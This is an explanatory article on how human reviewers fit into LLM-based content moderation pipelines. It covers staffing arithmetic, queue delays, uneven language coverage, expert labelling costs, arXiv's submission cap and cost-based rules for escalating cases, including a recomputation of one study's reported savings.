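# Human reviewers in LLM moderation pipelines: capacity, disagreement and the feedback from their errors

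## What a moderation pipeline is and what people do in it

Content moderation is deciding which posts, images, messages and chatbot answers a service will allow. On a large service, each item passes through a moderation pipeline, the sequence of automated filters, model judgements and human reviews that decides what happens to it. The service's policy is its written rules on what it allows, and a reviewer is a person who decides whether an item breaks them.

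Social media platforms run such pipelines on users' posts, and chatbot companies run them on what users ask and what the chatbot answers. Both kinds of company now use large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots, to judge content, and send a small share of cases to people. They record each person's decision as a label, such as "violates" or "does not violate", and engineers use these labels to train and test the next round of automated systems.

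### Two items on their way through

In one invented example, a user of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, complains about a former employer over several evenings and then asks when security guards in office buildings usually change shift. In another, a Facebook user greets friends with a word that others use as a slur.

The first filters in the pipeline are ones that need little computing power. Hash-matching turns a file into a short fingerprint and compares it with fingerprints of files the company has already banned, while a blocklist holds forbidden words or links. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists both among the company's detection tools. Matching finds copies very well but is poor at judging meaning. Meta (2022), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, illustrates this with a misleading health headline, a screenshot of the same headline, and a near-identical image in which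 two changed words make the headline accurate. A person can easily see that the filter should catch the screenshot and allow the corrected version, but this is hard for software. Neither of the two invented items matches anything on file.

The next stage is a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort content into categories. It gives each item a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to break a particular rule. At Meta, a separate enforcement system uses this score to delete the post, demote it or send it to a reviewer. A threshold is a score at which the treatment changes. The greeting probably scores high, because the word appears in many hateful posts. The question about the guards probably scores low unless the system also takes in the earlier evenings. OpenAI notes that some risks become clear only across a long conversation or several conversations.

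An LLM may then compare the item with the policy itself. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in experiments at Meta. A single prompt contains an instruction, the text of the policy, the content and details such as the account's biography, follower count and recent posts. The model writes out its reasoning and returns a label with a probability, to which engineers again apply a threshold. This takes far more computing power than a classifier score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that in some launches the company used as much as 16% of its total computing power on safety reasoning. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only what they flag to the slower model.

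Escalation means sending a case from an automated system to a person, or from one person to a more senior one. OpenAI's reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time. They may find a violation, ask for a more detailed review or dismiss the case. The Facebook post joins a queue, which Meta orders by how severe the possible harm is, how fast a post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. For a reclaimed slur, one of the examples in Meta's *How review teams work*, the company may give reviewers background on the word, and they can pass the post up to subject experts or the policy team.

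A person or an automated system then acts. OpenAI can issue a warning, restrict an account or ban it, and after a deeper investigation it notifies the police if a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others. Meta can remove the post or leave it up. Users of either service can appeal. In the last stage, which users do not see, the decision becomes a stored label and engineers retrain the classifier. Meta uses every reviewer decision in this way. If the reviewer mistakes the greeting for hate speech, one user loses a post and the next classifier is trained on a wrong example.

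### Counting right and wrong decisions

A classifier makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless item it flags, and a false negative is a violation it lets through. The invented counts below describe a classifier that has scored 100,000 messages, 100 of which break the policy.

| | Breaks the policy | Does not break it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 80 | 400 (false positives) | 480 |
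| Classifier lets it pass | 20 (false negatives) | 99,500 | 99,520 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that break the policy, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, here 80 of 480, or about 17%. A reviewer who works through the flagged messages will find five harmless ones for every violation, although the classifier flags only 0.4% of harmless messages.

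Raising the threshold flags fewer acceptable messages but misses more violations. Suppose a stricter setting flags 110 messages, 50 of them violations. Precision rises to 45% and recall drops to 50%. A company can use two thresholds at once, a high one for automatic removal and a lower one for human review.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless here. The classifier in the table is 99.58% accurate, but a program that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate. Real base rates can be even lower than the table's 0.1%. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts sampled at OpenAI and hateful content with threats in 0.017%.

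The table's figures depend on knowing which 100 messages break the policy, and in practice that knowledge comes from people. Companies test both models and reviewers against a gold set, a collection of items with carefully settled labels. OpenAI tested its policy-based models on such a set and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the settled labels under every policy supplied. If the gold labels are wrong, every figure computed from them is wrong too, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the error.

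### The five jobs

People first write the standard. A policy needs examples as well as definitions, because most of the difficulty is in borderline cases. Markov and colleagues distinguished between hateful content that calls for violence, derogatory stereotypes, and hateful remarks that someone quotes in order to comment on them. They held regular sessions on ambiguous cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. Liu and colleagues report that policy makers at Meta begin by labelling a few hundred examples themselves, and those labels define the correct answer for everyone who comes later.

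People also decide escalated cases, the job most outsiders associate with moderators. Hearing appeals is similar work, except that a decision already exists and the user may have supplied new information. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) reserves the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts for people.

Auditors check the work of others, human or automated. The low base rate is a problem here too, because if auditors draw labels at random, nearly all of them concern harmless content and agreement looks excellent. Markov and colleagues instead took, for each category, ten items that annotators (their term for people who label data) had marked as undesired and ten that the model scored above 50%. The first ten expose false positives, and the second ten give an estimate of recall. This is a sensible way to save effort, but neither group will include a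 violation that both the annotator and the model missed. Finding those requires a large audit sample, meaning items drawn at random regardless of their score.

The remaining job is labelling training data. Some labellers classify content according to the policy. Others, known as raters, compare or score a chatbot's answers so that engineers can train it to give better ones. Expert labels are slow to produce. Liu and colleagues estimate that expert reviewers take a couple of months to train and then produce a few hundred labels a week.

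One decision can serve several of these purposes at once. If a reviewer restores the Facebook greeting on appeal, the decision settles the user's case, shows that the earlier decision was wrong, and gives the next classifier an example of permitted use. If the case is instructive enough, the policy team may also add it to the gold set or write an exception into the rules. This is efficient, but each purpose calls for different cases and different care, so a queue of user complaints may not be a good source of training data. Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported. Many of those posts were harmless or trivial, and the company found that many of the resulting decisions did little to improve its technology.

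Some recorded actions are also imperfect labels for the content. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, a policy page updated in July 2026, lists severity and past violations among the factors that determine a penalty. If two users write the same forbidden sentence, one can receive a warning while the other loses their account. A classifier trained on these penalties would learn something about the users' histories as well as about the sentence.

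### How the arrangement arose

People did all the work in early moderation. From the early 1990s, America Online relied on volunteers to watch its chat rooms and message boards, with about 14,000 at the programme's peak. YouTube's first moderation team reviewed all the content that users flagged and worked out its standards along the way (Type Investigations, 2016). Its guiding question was "Can I share this video with my family?" The company's first rule booklet for the team, from autumn 2006, was about six pages long.

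Automation started with lists of forbidden words. *The History of Automated Text Moderation* (2023) describes these as the simplest of five successive technologies and notes that many platforms still keep a list for some sensitive terms. Hash-matching became the usual tool against known images of child sexual abuse and known terrorist material. Trained classifiers went further because they could score text that nobody had seen before. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach's *Algorithmic content moderation* uses that term for both hash-matching and predictive models.

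The best-known classifier of this period was Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. A publisher sent it a comment and received a score for "toxicity", roughly the chance that the comment was rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak of 500 million requests a day. Perspective scored text in isolation, so the greeting and the insult would have received the same score. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

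According to the digital-rights group EFF, the pandemic pushed platforms towards automation because companies suddenly had fewer moderators at work and far more traffic. Facebook (now Meta) announced in *How We Review Content* (2020) that automated systems would be the first to review more content across all types of violation. Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) reported that, of the content Meta acted on, technology found over 90% before any user reported it in most categories. This figure excludes violations that nobody found.

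Markov and colleagues applied the method to LLM products in OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier. They started from a small GPT model and trained it to predict eight categories, including self-harm, harassment and sexual content involving minors. Public datasets were a poor fit because real prompts were longer and looked different, so they drew new examples from the company's own traffic. They picked some at random, some because the current model scored them highly, and some because their score was close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. In a comparison, about 40% of the items chosen by the combined method had at least one undesired label, against 3.4% of items chosen purely at random, so labellers found far more undesired content in the same number of items.

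Some labels were still wrong. The team looked for them by splitting the training data in two, training a model on each half and using it to score the other half. They flagged the examples where the score and label disagreed, and auditors checked a random sample of these. If more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, annotators relabelled the whole flagged group.

A classifier of this type never receives the policy as input. It learns an approximation of the rule only from labelled examples, so changing the rule requires new labels and new training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, take the policy text together with the content, so a developer can change the rule by editing a document. By March 2026 OpenAI was publishing ready-made policies in that form, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

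The older tools are still in use. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy, and that the reasoning model is too slow and expensive to run on everything. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes LLMs as handling ambiguous cases, behind smaller and faster models. The pipeline of 2026 therefore has layers of blocklists and hashes from the earliest period, classifiers like those of 2022, LLMs that apply a written policy, and people. The proportions are shifting. Meta is testing LLM-based enforcement while it cuts back on outside moderators, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The newer models also depend on human judgement, since OpenAI trained its internal policy-reasoning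 model by rewarding it for matching the correct judgements of human experts.

### Volume, disagreement and feedback

Users of Facebook and Instagram post billions of items a day. A classifier that flagged content at the rate in the table above would produce 4.8 million cases from a billion posts, most of them harmless. No company can have people review every post, and even the flagged posts may be too many, so companies have to decide how many reviewers to employ and which cases they see.

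More staff would not settle which answer is right. Markov and colleagues blame imprecise instructions for much of the inconsistency in their labels, and better instructions helped. But they also call the boundaries between categories inherently subjective, and Kath and colleagues cite a dataset of mostly implicit toxicity on which human annotators reached only moderate agreement. Two careful reviewers can disagree about the same greeting under the same policy, and the post's column in the table then depends on which of them the company happens to ask.

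The third difficulty is feedback, in which human errors enter the models and the models influence what people label next. With Perspective, an error can spread even when no reviewer is involved. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers in which researchers used it to filter LLM training text, and 61 in which they used it to help evaluate LLMs. Jigsaw's early tests had shown that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. A developer who filtered training text with that score would remove such sentences, and one who then graded the finished model with the same score would rate it better for not producing them.

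## How much people can review

A company's review capacity is the number of reviewers times the hours each one works and the items each one decides in an hour. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023. If each reviewer spent 30 seconds on an item and worked 160 hours a month, one person would decide 19,200 items a month and the whole workforce 288 million, about 0.5% of the posts. Reviewing every post once would take about 3.1 million reviewers.

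The 30-second figure is an assumption. When Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) simulated review on Twitter (now X) in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, they chose the more cautious values of 100 tweets an hour and three people judging each tweet independently. At that pace, Facebook's 15,000 reviewers would review 0.13% of posts.

More recent headcounts come from the transparency reports that the European Union requires of large platforms under its Digital Services Act. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists reviewers for each official EU language, 7,932 in total, who also cover Instagram. About 4,600 more worldwide handle material such as nudity, where language rarely matters. Meta also says around 40,000 people work on safety and security, not all of them reviewers. Even if all 40,000 did nothing but review posts at 30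 seconds each, they would see 1.3% of the 2023 volume.

These reports count removals, which are a poor measure of how many items people reviewed and left up. In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million pieces of non-advertising content from Facebook in the EU, 81% of them automatically. Nearly half were spam, and without spam the automated share falls to 66%. The automated share was 15% for bullying and harassment and 11% for violence and incitement. So people still make most of the removals in categories where the meaning of the words matters most.

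TikTok removed more than 188 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them by automated means, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). Other methods accounted for fewer than 5.7 million removals. Comparisons between companies are unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that reported automation ranged from nearly total at TikTok to almost none at X, and that platforms' figures for automated moderation were often inconsistent across types of official filing.

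### From flags to staff

Since people cannot look at everything, the number of reviewers a company needs depends on how many items its classifier flags. That number follows from four quantities:

flags = volume × [base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. The table compares two false-positive rates for an invented chatbot service that produces one billion outputs a day, 0.1% of which break its policy. It assumes that the classifier has 95% recall and that a reviewer decides 360 items a day, or one a minute for six hours.

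| | 1% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 950,000 | 950,000 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 9,990,000 | 999,000 |
| Total flags a day | 10.9 million | 1.9 million |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.7% | 48.7% |
| Reviewers needed each day | about 30,400 | about 5,400 |

A classifier that is right about 99% of harmless outputs would require twice as many reviewers as Facebook had in 2023. These figures count only the reviewers needed on any one day. If each works five days a week, the total staff rises to about 42,500 in the first case and 7,600 in the second.

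Recall has much less effect on staffing. Raising it from 95% to 99% would add only 40,000 flags a day, enough work for about 111 more people, and would catch four-fifths of the violations the classifier now misses. The savings come from reducing false positives, provided that this is done with a better model and not a higher threshold, which would also lower recall.

A company with more flags than its reviewers can check can have them start with the worst cases and stop when the day ends. Tonneau and colleagues simulated this using all 375 million public tweets, including retweets, from one day in September 2022. Native speakers labelled a sample of 540,000. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, from which the researchers estimated about 225,000 new hateful tweets a day. None of the classifiers they tried could reliably separate hateful tweets from merely offensive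 ones, but about half of the hateful tweets were in the highest-scoring 3.2%.

The simulated reviewers checked tweets in an order based on this score and the likes, replies and shares each tweet had received in its first ten minutes. Tonneau and colleagues used the moderator numbers that X reported in 2023 and assumed that 31% of those moderators worked on hate speech. In the simulation, that workforce prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over the six languages with reported staffing.

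They then estimated the cost of a larger workforce at $20 an hour for English, with wages adjusted for other languages. Preventing 80% of the engagement in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. On revenue of $5.08 billion, that is about $66 million, enough to pay roughly 1,100 people to work eight hours a day, every day of the year. The researchers conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits.

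The argument is persuasive for English, since the UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover, but it is weaker as a claim about human review in general. Covering all eight languages would cost 7.9% of revenue, for text alone and for one kind of violation. That estimate is based on hourly wages, so recruitment and training would add to it. The simulation also assumes that reviewers act shortly after a tweet appears, which they can do only if the queue is short.

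### Why queues grow before capacity runs out

A team can have enough reviewers for the average day and still keep users waiting for hours. The simplest case in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has one reviewer, items that arrive at random moments and review times that vary randomly around an average. The average time from an item's arrival to its decision is then

time in system = 1 / (items reviewed per hour − items arriving per hour)

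For a reviewer who can handle 60 items an hour, it gives these results:

| Arrivals an hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes | 9 |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 19 |
| 59.4 | 99% | 100 minutes | 99 |

Between the second row and the last, arrivals rise by 10% and the delay grows tenfold. This happens because a reviewer cannot use a quiet spell to work ahead on the next rush, and one who is nearly always busy has very little spare time to clear the backlog a rush leaves. Suppose arrivals jump from 54 to 90 an hour for two hours, perhaps after a terrorist attack. The backlog grows by 60 items. Once arrivals return to normal, the reviewer can handle only six more items an hour than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes about ten hours. If arrivals stay above 60 an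 hour, the queue grows without limit.

The delay stays at ten minutes because reviewers are idle for 10% of their shift, so cutting staff to remove that idle time would make the delay longer.

Delay matters because most of the harm from a post happens while people are seeing it. Lykouris and Weng give each post in their model a limited lifetime, after which nobody views it and a decision can't protect anyone. They also point out that a congested queue delays the labels the classifier learns from. Because arrivals and staffing fluctuate, their rule for sending cases to reviewers accounts for the current backlog.

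Meta's EU report gives some idea of real delays. Between January and June 2025, users sent about 654,000 notices alleging illegal content on Facebook. Meta says that people review all of them except duplicates, which receive the decision already made. The median time to a first action was 9.2 hours. Some of that time is spent on review, since difficult legal questions go to specialists, but evidently a notice that takes minutes to review can still wait hours for a decision.

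Sharing a queue greatly shortens the time to a decision. Ten reviewers who each handle 60 items an hour, drawing on a single queue with 594 arrivals an hour, are just as busy as the lone reviewer in the last row of the table. Their average time to a decision is about 11 minutes instead of 100, because one of them is usually about to finish an item. This advantage disappears when language differences force a company to divide its reviewers into small groups that cannot do each other's work.

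### Languages

Meta had 3,045 reviewers for Spanish and 635 for German in the first half of 2025, but three each for Estonian and Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. The company says it can redeploy staff quickly when demand surges in one country. This works for nudity, which reviewers can judge without knowing the local language, but it doesn't help much with a threat written in Maltese. Meta has no dedicated Maltese capacity when its only reviewer for that language is off work.

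Reviewer coverage is uneven among the larger languages too. Germany and Austria together have about 37 million monthly Facebook users, or about 58,000 for each German-language reviewer. Poland has 24.5 million, or about 181,000 for each Polish-language reviewer. These ratios are rough, because the reviewers also work on Instagram and people do not always post in the language of the country they live in.

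*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators with the volume of content in each language. It found large differences across platforms, with X among the most unequal. According to The Media Leader's report on the study, X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although Italian posts were 78 times as common. Portuguese received 9% of the allocation for English, and Arabic and Spanish received 7% each. YouTube, by contrast, gave most of the languages it covered proportionately more moderators than English.

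The benefit of adding reviewers therefore depends on the language they read. In the Twitter simulation, about 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent a large share of engagement with hateful tweets in German. Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a comparable result, partly because there were more tweets and the classifiers ranked them less well. At the staffing levels X reported, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated.

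### Training, turnover and psychological harm

Platforms can in principle add reviewers fairly quickly because they outsource much of the work (Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, 2025, *Inside content moderation*). Meta says its partner companies let it expand across time zones and languages. But new reviewers need to learn the policy before their decisions are reliable. At Meta, those who handle allegedly illegal content receive several weeks of training, and the company continues to train and test reviewers after that.

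Because reviewers leave and have to be replaced, some of the workforce is always in training. If training takes two months and reviewers stay for three years on average, about 6% are in training at any time. If they stay for one year, the share is 17%, and a team of 1,000 has only about 830 people making decisions. These figures are invented, because Meta's report gives headcounts but not the rate at which reviewers leave. The headcounts therefore overstate capacity by an unknown amount, and they don't show how many decisions beginners make.

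One reason moderators leave is the material they review. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, described the work to Elton as a stream of pornography, terrorist content, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm, accidents and animal abuse. Meta acknowledges that its review teams sometimes have to look at graphic content. Its contracts with outside firms require psychological support, which can include individual and group sessions and a 24-hour programme with clinical services.

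One former moderator's account and a list of support services are good evidence that reviewers see disturbing things and that at least one large employer treats the exposure as a risk to their health. They do not show how common injury is, how many people use the services, or how many recover. A company would need a rate of illness to set a safe number of hours, and neither source gives one.

Limiting hours to protect reviewers increases the number of people needed. In the chatbot example, cutting each person's reviewing time from six hours a day to five would raise the daily requirement from 30,400 people to about 36,500.

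Better classifiers can also make the job harder to bear, because removing harmless material from the queue leaves a higher proportion of violations. In the example, a reviewer who checks 360 items a day sees about 31 violations when the false-positive rate is 1% and about 175 when it is 0.1%. The same 950,000 violations are divided among 5,400 reviewers instead of 30,400. A manager who plans staffing only by the number of items would miss this increase. The violations may not be graphic, though, and a day of reviewing spam is different from a day of reviewing child abuse.

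### What expert labels cost

The labels that companies use to define the correct answer have to be right, and they take much longer to produce than queue decisions, which have to be quick. Meta's experts need a couple of months of training and produce only a few hundred of these labels a week. Liu and colleagues add that the labels often go through several rounds of review, feedback and correction, each of which adds several weeks.

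Liu and colleagues do not say whether one expert or a team produces the few hundred labels a week. One person working full time who produced 300 labels a week would spend about eight minutes on each, about 16 times the 30 seconds assumed for a queue decision. A team producing the same number would spend more working time on each label.

Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the labelling cost at least tenfold. For example, at 300 a week, 3,000 labels take ten weeks. Training takes another two months and corrections three weeks, so the set is ready after about five months if the policy hasn't changed in the meantime.

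The same researchers reduced the number of labels needed by training models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the task repeatedly and receives a reward for good answers. With a few hundred examples, these models often matched or beat models that had learned by imitating tens of thousands of labelled ones. On the three Meta tasks they studied, reinforcement learning needed ten to a hundred times fewer labelled examples.

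That is a large gain for training, and it makes expert labelling look more affordable despite the tenfold cost. It doesn't reduce the work in the review queue, where each case needs its own decision. Engineers also need enough expert labels to test the finished model, particularly for rare violations. And in a training set of only 300 examples, ten mislabelled ones are over 3% of the data.

### arXiv's cap on submissions

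All of this becomes harder when an item takes almost no effort to produce but a person still needs time to check it. A clear example from outside social media is arXiv, a public repository where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Its volunteer moderators check whether submissions meet scholarly standards, not whether they are hateful, but they face the same imbalance between the effort of producing an item and the time needed to check it.

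*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total doubled in eight years, then nearly doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. AI tools are one cause of the rise. They also speed up honest research, and arXiv allows authors to use them if they disclose it and the work meets its standards. But moderators were seeing more papers with very little content, and more that were dense and written by AI.

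The number of moderators is harder to establish. An older article in Scientific American put it at about 200 volunteers for roughly 150 categories, with each handling up to 30 papers a day. If there were still 200 in September 2026, each would average about seven papers a day. That average is misleading, as with languages, because a specialist in algebraic geometry can't clear the backlog in machine learning.

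Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending in many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv had already stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science, begun to require that an established author endorse each new author, and, in May 2026, announced one-year bans for people who submitted AI-written junk.

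On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a calendar month and three active submissions at once. Until then, moderators had used their discretion to restrict unusually prolific authors, which was enough while there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write. Boboris calls the new rule a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve its tools and procedures. In terms of the queueing formula, arXiv could not raise the number of items reviewed per hour quickly enough, so it tried to lower the number arriving. Meta also limits how fast an account can post, though its target is bots.

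A cap like this also stops some good work. A researcher with three sound papers in a month has to hold one back, because the rule is designed to work without anyone reading the papers first.

Submissions did not fall in the first month of the author cap. Jones (2026), in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. Because October is a day longer, the daily rate rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. One month is too short to judge the policy, and submissions could keep rising even if every author obeyed the cap, because it limits papers per person and not the number of people who submit.

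## Choosing which cases go to a person

The usual way to choose cases for human review is to set two thresholds, remove content that scores above the higher one, allow content that scores below the lower one, and send the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng find this design in published work from Facebook, including *QUEST* (Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues, 2021). *QUEST* uses queueing theory and simulation to study how to run such a review system.

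The aim is to spend reviewers' time on cases where they might change the decision. A reviewer will almost always confirm the removal of a post that scores 0.97, but could decide either way on one that scores 0.5.

But review doesn't always help when a post's score is middling. Suppose every post of one kind does 0.1 points of harm. The average is close to zero, so these posts look borderline, yet removal is right every time and a reviewer adds nothing. In a second kind, nine posts in ten do 1 point of good and the tenth does 5 points of harm. These posts do 0.4 points of good on average, so a system that goes by the average keeps them all, although a reviewer who picked out the bad ones would prevent 0.5 points of harm per post. Lykouris and Weng therefore argue that a routing rule should account for both the average and the variation among posts of a given kind. They also object that fixed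 thresholds send the same band of scores to reviewers whether the queue is empty or hours long.

### When a review is worth its cost

The thresholds should follow from what reviews and mistakes cost. Suppose first that every mistake costs the same, whether it leaves up a violation or removes a harmless post. The expected cost of each option is then

trusting the model = model's error probability × cost of a mistake

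asking a reviewer = cost of a review + reviewer's error probability × cost of a mistake

Asking the reviewer is cheaper when

model's error probability − reviewer's error probability > cost of a review / cost of a mistake

If a review costs 5 cents, a mistake costs a dollar and reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the platform should escalate whenever the model has more than a 15% chance of being wrong. If a review costs 64 cents, the cut-off rises to 74%. No yes-or-no decision should reach that cut-off, because the platform could reverse any answer it knew was more likely to be wrong than right. Perfect reviewers would lower the cut-off only to 64%, which is still too high for a yes-or-no decision to reach. At that price, human review isn't worth buying unless the reviewer also provides something else, such as a label for training.

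The rule depends on the reviewer's error rate for each case, and cases that are hard for the model are often hard for reviewers too. On a post containing a reclaimed slur, the model might have a 30% chance of being wrong and the reviewer 28%. With a ratio of 0.05, that two-point difference is too small to justify a review. A post in a dialect that the model handles badly might have error rates of 12% and 2%, so it is worth sending. A two-threshold rule would send the post with the slur first, because the model is less certain about it.

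Leaving up a toxic comment and removing a harmless one are rarely equally harmful. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) assigns a penalty of 5 to the first mistake, 1 to the second and 0.5 to a review. The table applies those penalties to four comments, first with perfect reviewers, as in Yadav's model, and then with reviewers who misjudge 10% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones.

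| Chance that the comment is toxic | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Cost of review, perfect reviewer | Cost of review, 10% error | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.62 | Leave up in both cases |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 | Review in both cases |
| 40% | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.76 | Review if perfect, otherwise remove |
| 70% | 3.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.88 | Remove in both cases |

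With perfect reviewers, the cost rule sets two thresholds and sends comments with a 10% to 50% chance of being toxic to review. This range is in the lower half of the scale because missing a toxic comment costs more than removing a harmless one. Reviewer error narrows the range to between about 13% and 29%. A platform that assumed its reviewers were always right would pay for many reviews that made its decisions worse on average.

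### Predicting when an LLM is wrong

To apply the rule, a platform needs to estimate how likely the model is to be wrong about each item. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second, much simpler model to do this.

They first asked an LLM whether an item belonged to a given content category and had it reply with a single digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 for inconclusive evidence or 3 for an inconclusive definition. A one-digit answer makes the model's uncertainty easy to measure, because an LLM assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. For example, probabilities of 0.55 for "1" and 0.43 for "0" show that the choice was close.

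The second model, which they call a meta-model, combined several kinds of signal:

- measures computed from these probabilities, such as the highest one, the gap between the top two, and entropy, which is larger when the probability is spread over more answers;
- the LLM's stated confidence, as a number from 0 to 100 and as a band from "very low" to "very high";
- whether it had answered 2 or 3, which also suggests where to send the case. The researchers would send missing evidence to a senior reviewer, and treat an unclear definition as a reason to revise the policy or retrain the model.

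The researchers trained the meta-model on items with known correct labels. It uses ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the signals and keeps the weights small, which helps because these signals overlap heavily. A further step converts the sum into a probability that the LLM is right, and the system escalates the item if that probability falls below a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the lowest cost on data they had set aside.

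The tests covered nine LLMs from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families on two datasets. The first was OpenAI's public moderation dataset of 1,680 English texts, covering hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Two models have no results on it, one because its output was hard to parse and the other because it needed too much computing power. The second dataset had 1,500 short videos in 12 languages across three categories: death, injury and military conflict; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and children's content.

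On text, the meta-model separated right answers from wrong ones better than the best single probability measure for all seven LLMs. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher trust score than a randomly chosen wrong one (50% is no better than guessing). AUROC rose from 83.6% to 93.5% for gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but only from 90.5% to 90.6% for the larger gpt-4o.

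The video results were weaker. AUROC rose for three LLMs and fell for six, mostly by less than a percentage point, though for gemini-2.5-flash-lite it dropped from 75% to 68%. The video meta-model had only about 800 training examples, compared with about 3,500 for text, and the material was harder, so it isn't clear which of the two explains the weaker results.

### Checking the reported savings

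For gpt-4o-mini on text, the study reported a cost of $132 and 331 escalations with the best single signal, compared with a cost of $127 for trusting the LLM every time. The meta-model reduced the cost to $38 and the escalations to 148.

Bachar and colleagues based the cost of a review on reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of a mistake on the business they expected to lose when customers left over undetected errors. They set the first at about 0.64 of the second. Their formula for the total is

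reported cost = mistake cost × missed errors + (review cost − mistake cost) × caught errors + review cost × needless reviews

The middle term appears to credit caught errors twice. The first term already leaves them out of the missed errors, which saves the cost of a mistake, and the middle term then subtracts that cost again. The researchers describe the total as relative to always trusting the LLM, which would explain the subtraction. But on that basis a missed error should add nothing, because always trusting the LLM would have missed it too.

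The published figures are enough to redo the sum. The text test set contained 150 LLM errors, so if always trusting the model costs $127, each mistake costs about 84.7 cents and each review about 54.2 cents. The 148 reviews then cost $80.20. Putting these values into the formula gives

38 = 127 + 80.20 − 2 × 0.847 × caught errors

so the meta-model caught about 100 of the 150 errors. It missed about 50, which cost $42.30. Adding the $80.20 for reviews gives a total of about $122.50.

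| gpt-4o-mini on text | Always trust | Best single signal | Meta-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 0 | 331 | 148 |
| Errors caught, of 150 | 0 | about 103 | about 100 |
| Reported cost | $127 | $132 | $38 |
| Cost of missed errors | $127 | $39.80 | $42.30 |
| Cost of reviews | $0 | $179.40 | $80.20 |
| Recomputed total | $127 | $219.20 | $122.50 |

The meta-model still improves on the single signal, since it caught almost as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. But its saving over not using reviewers at all shrinks from $89 to about $4.50. Under the cost rule, a ratio of 0.64 means that escalation saves money only if more than 64% of the escalated answers are wrong. About 68% of the meta-model's escalated answers were wrong, only slightly above that threshold, compared with 31% of the single signal's.

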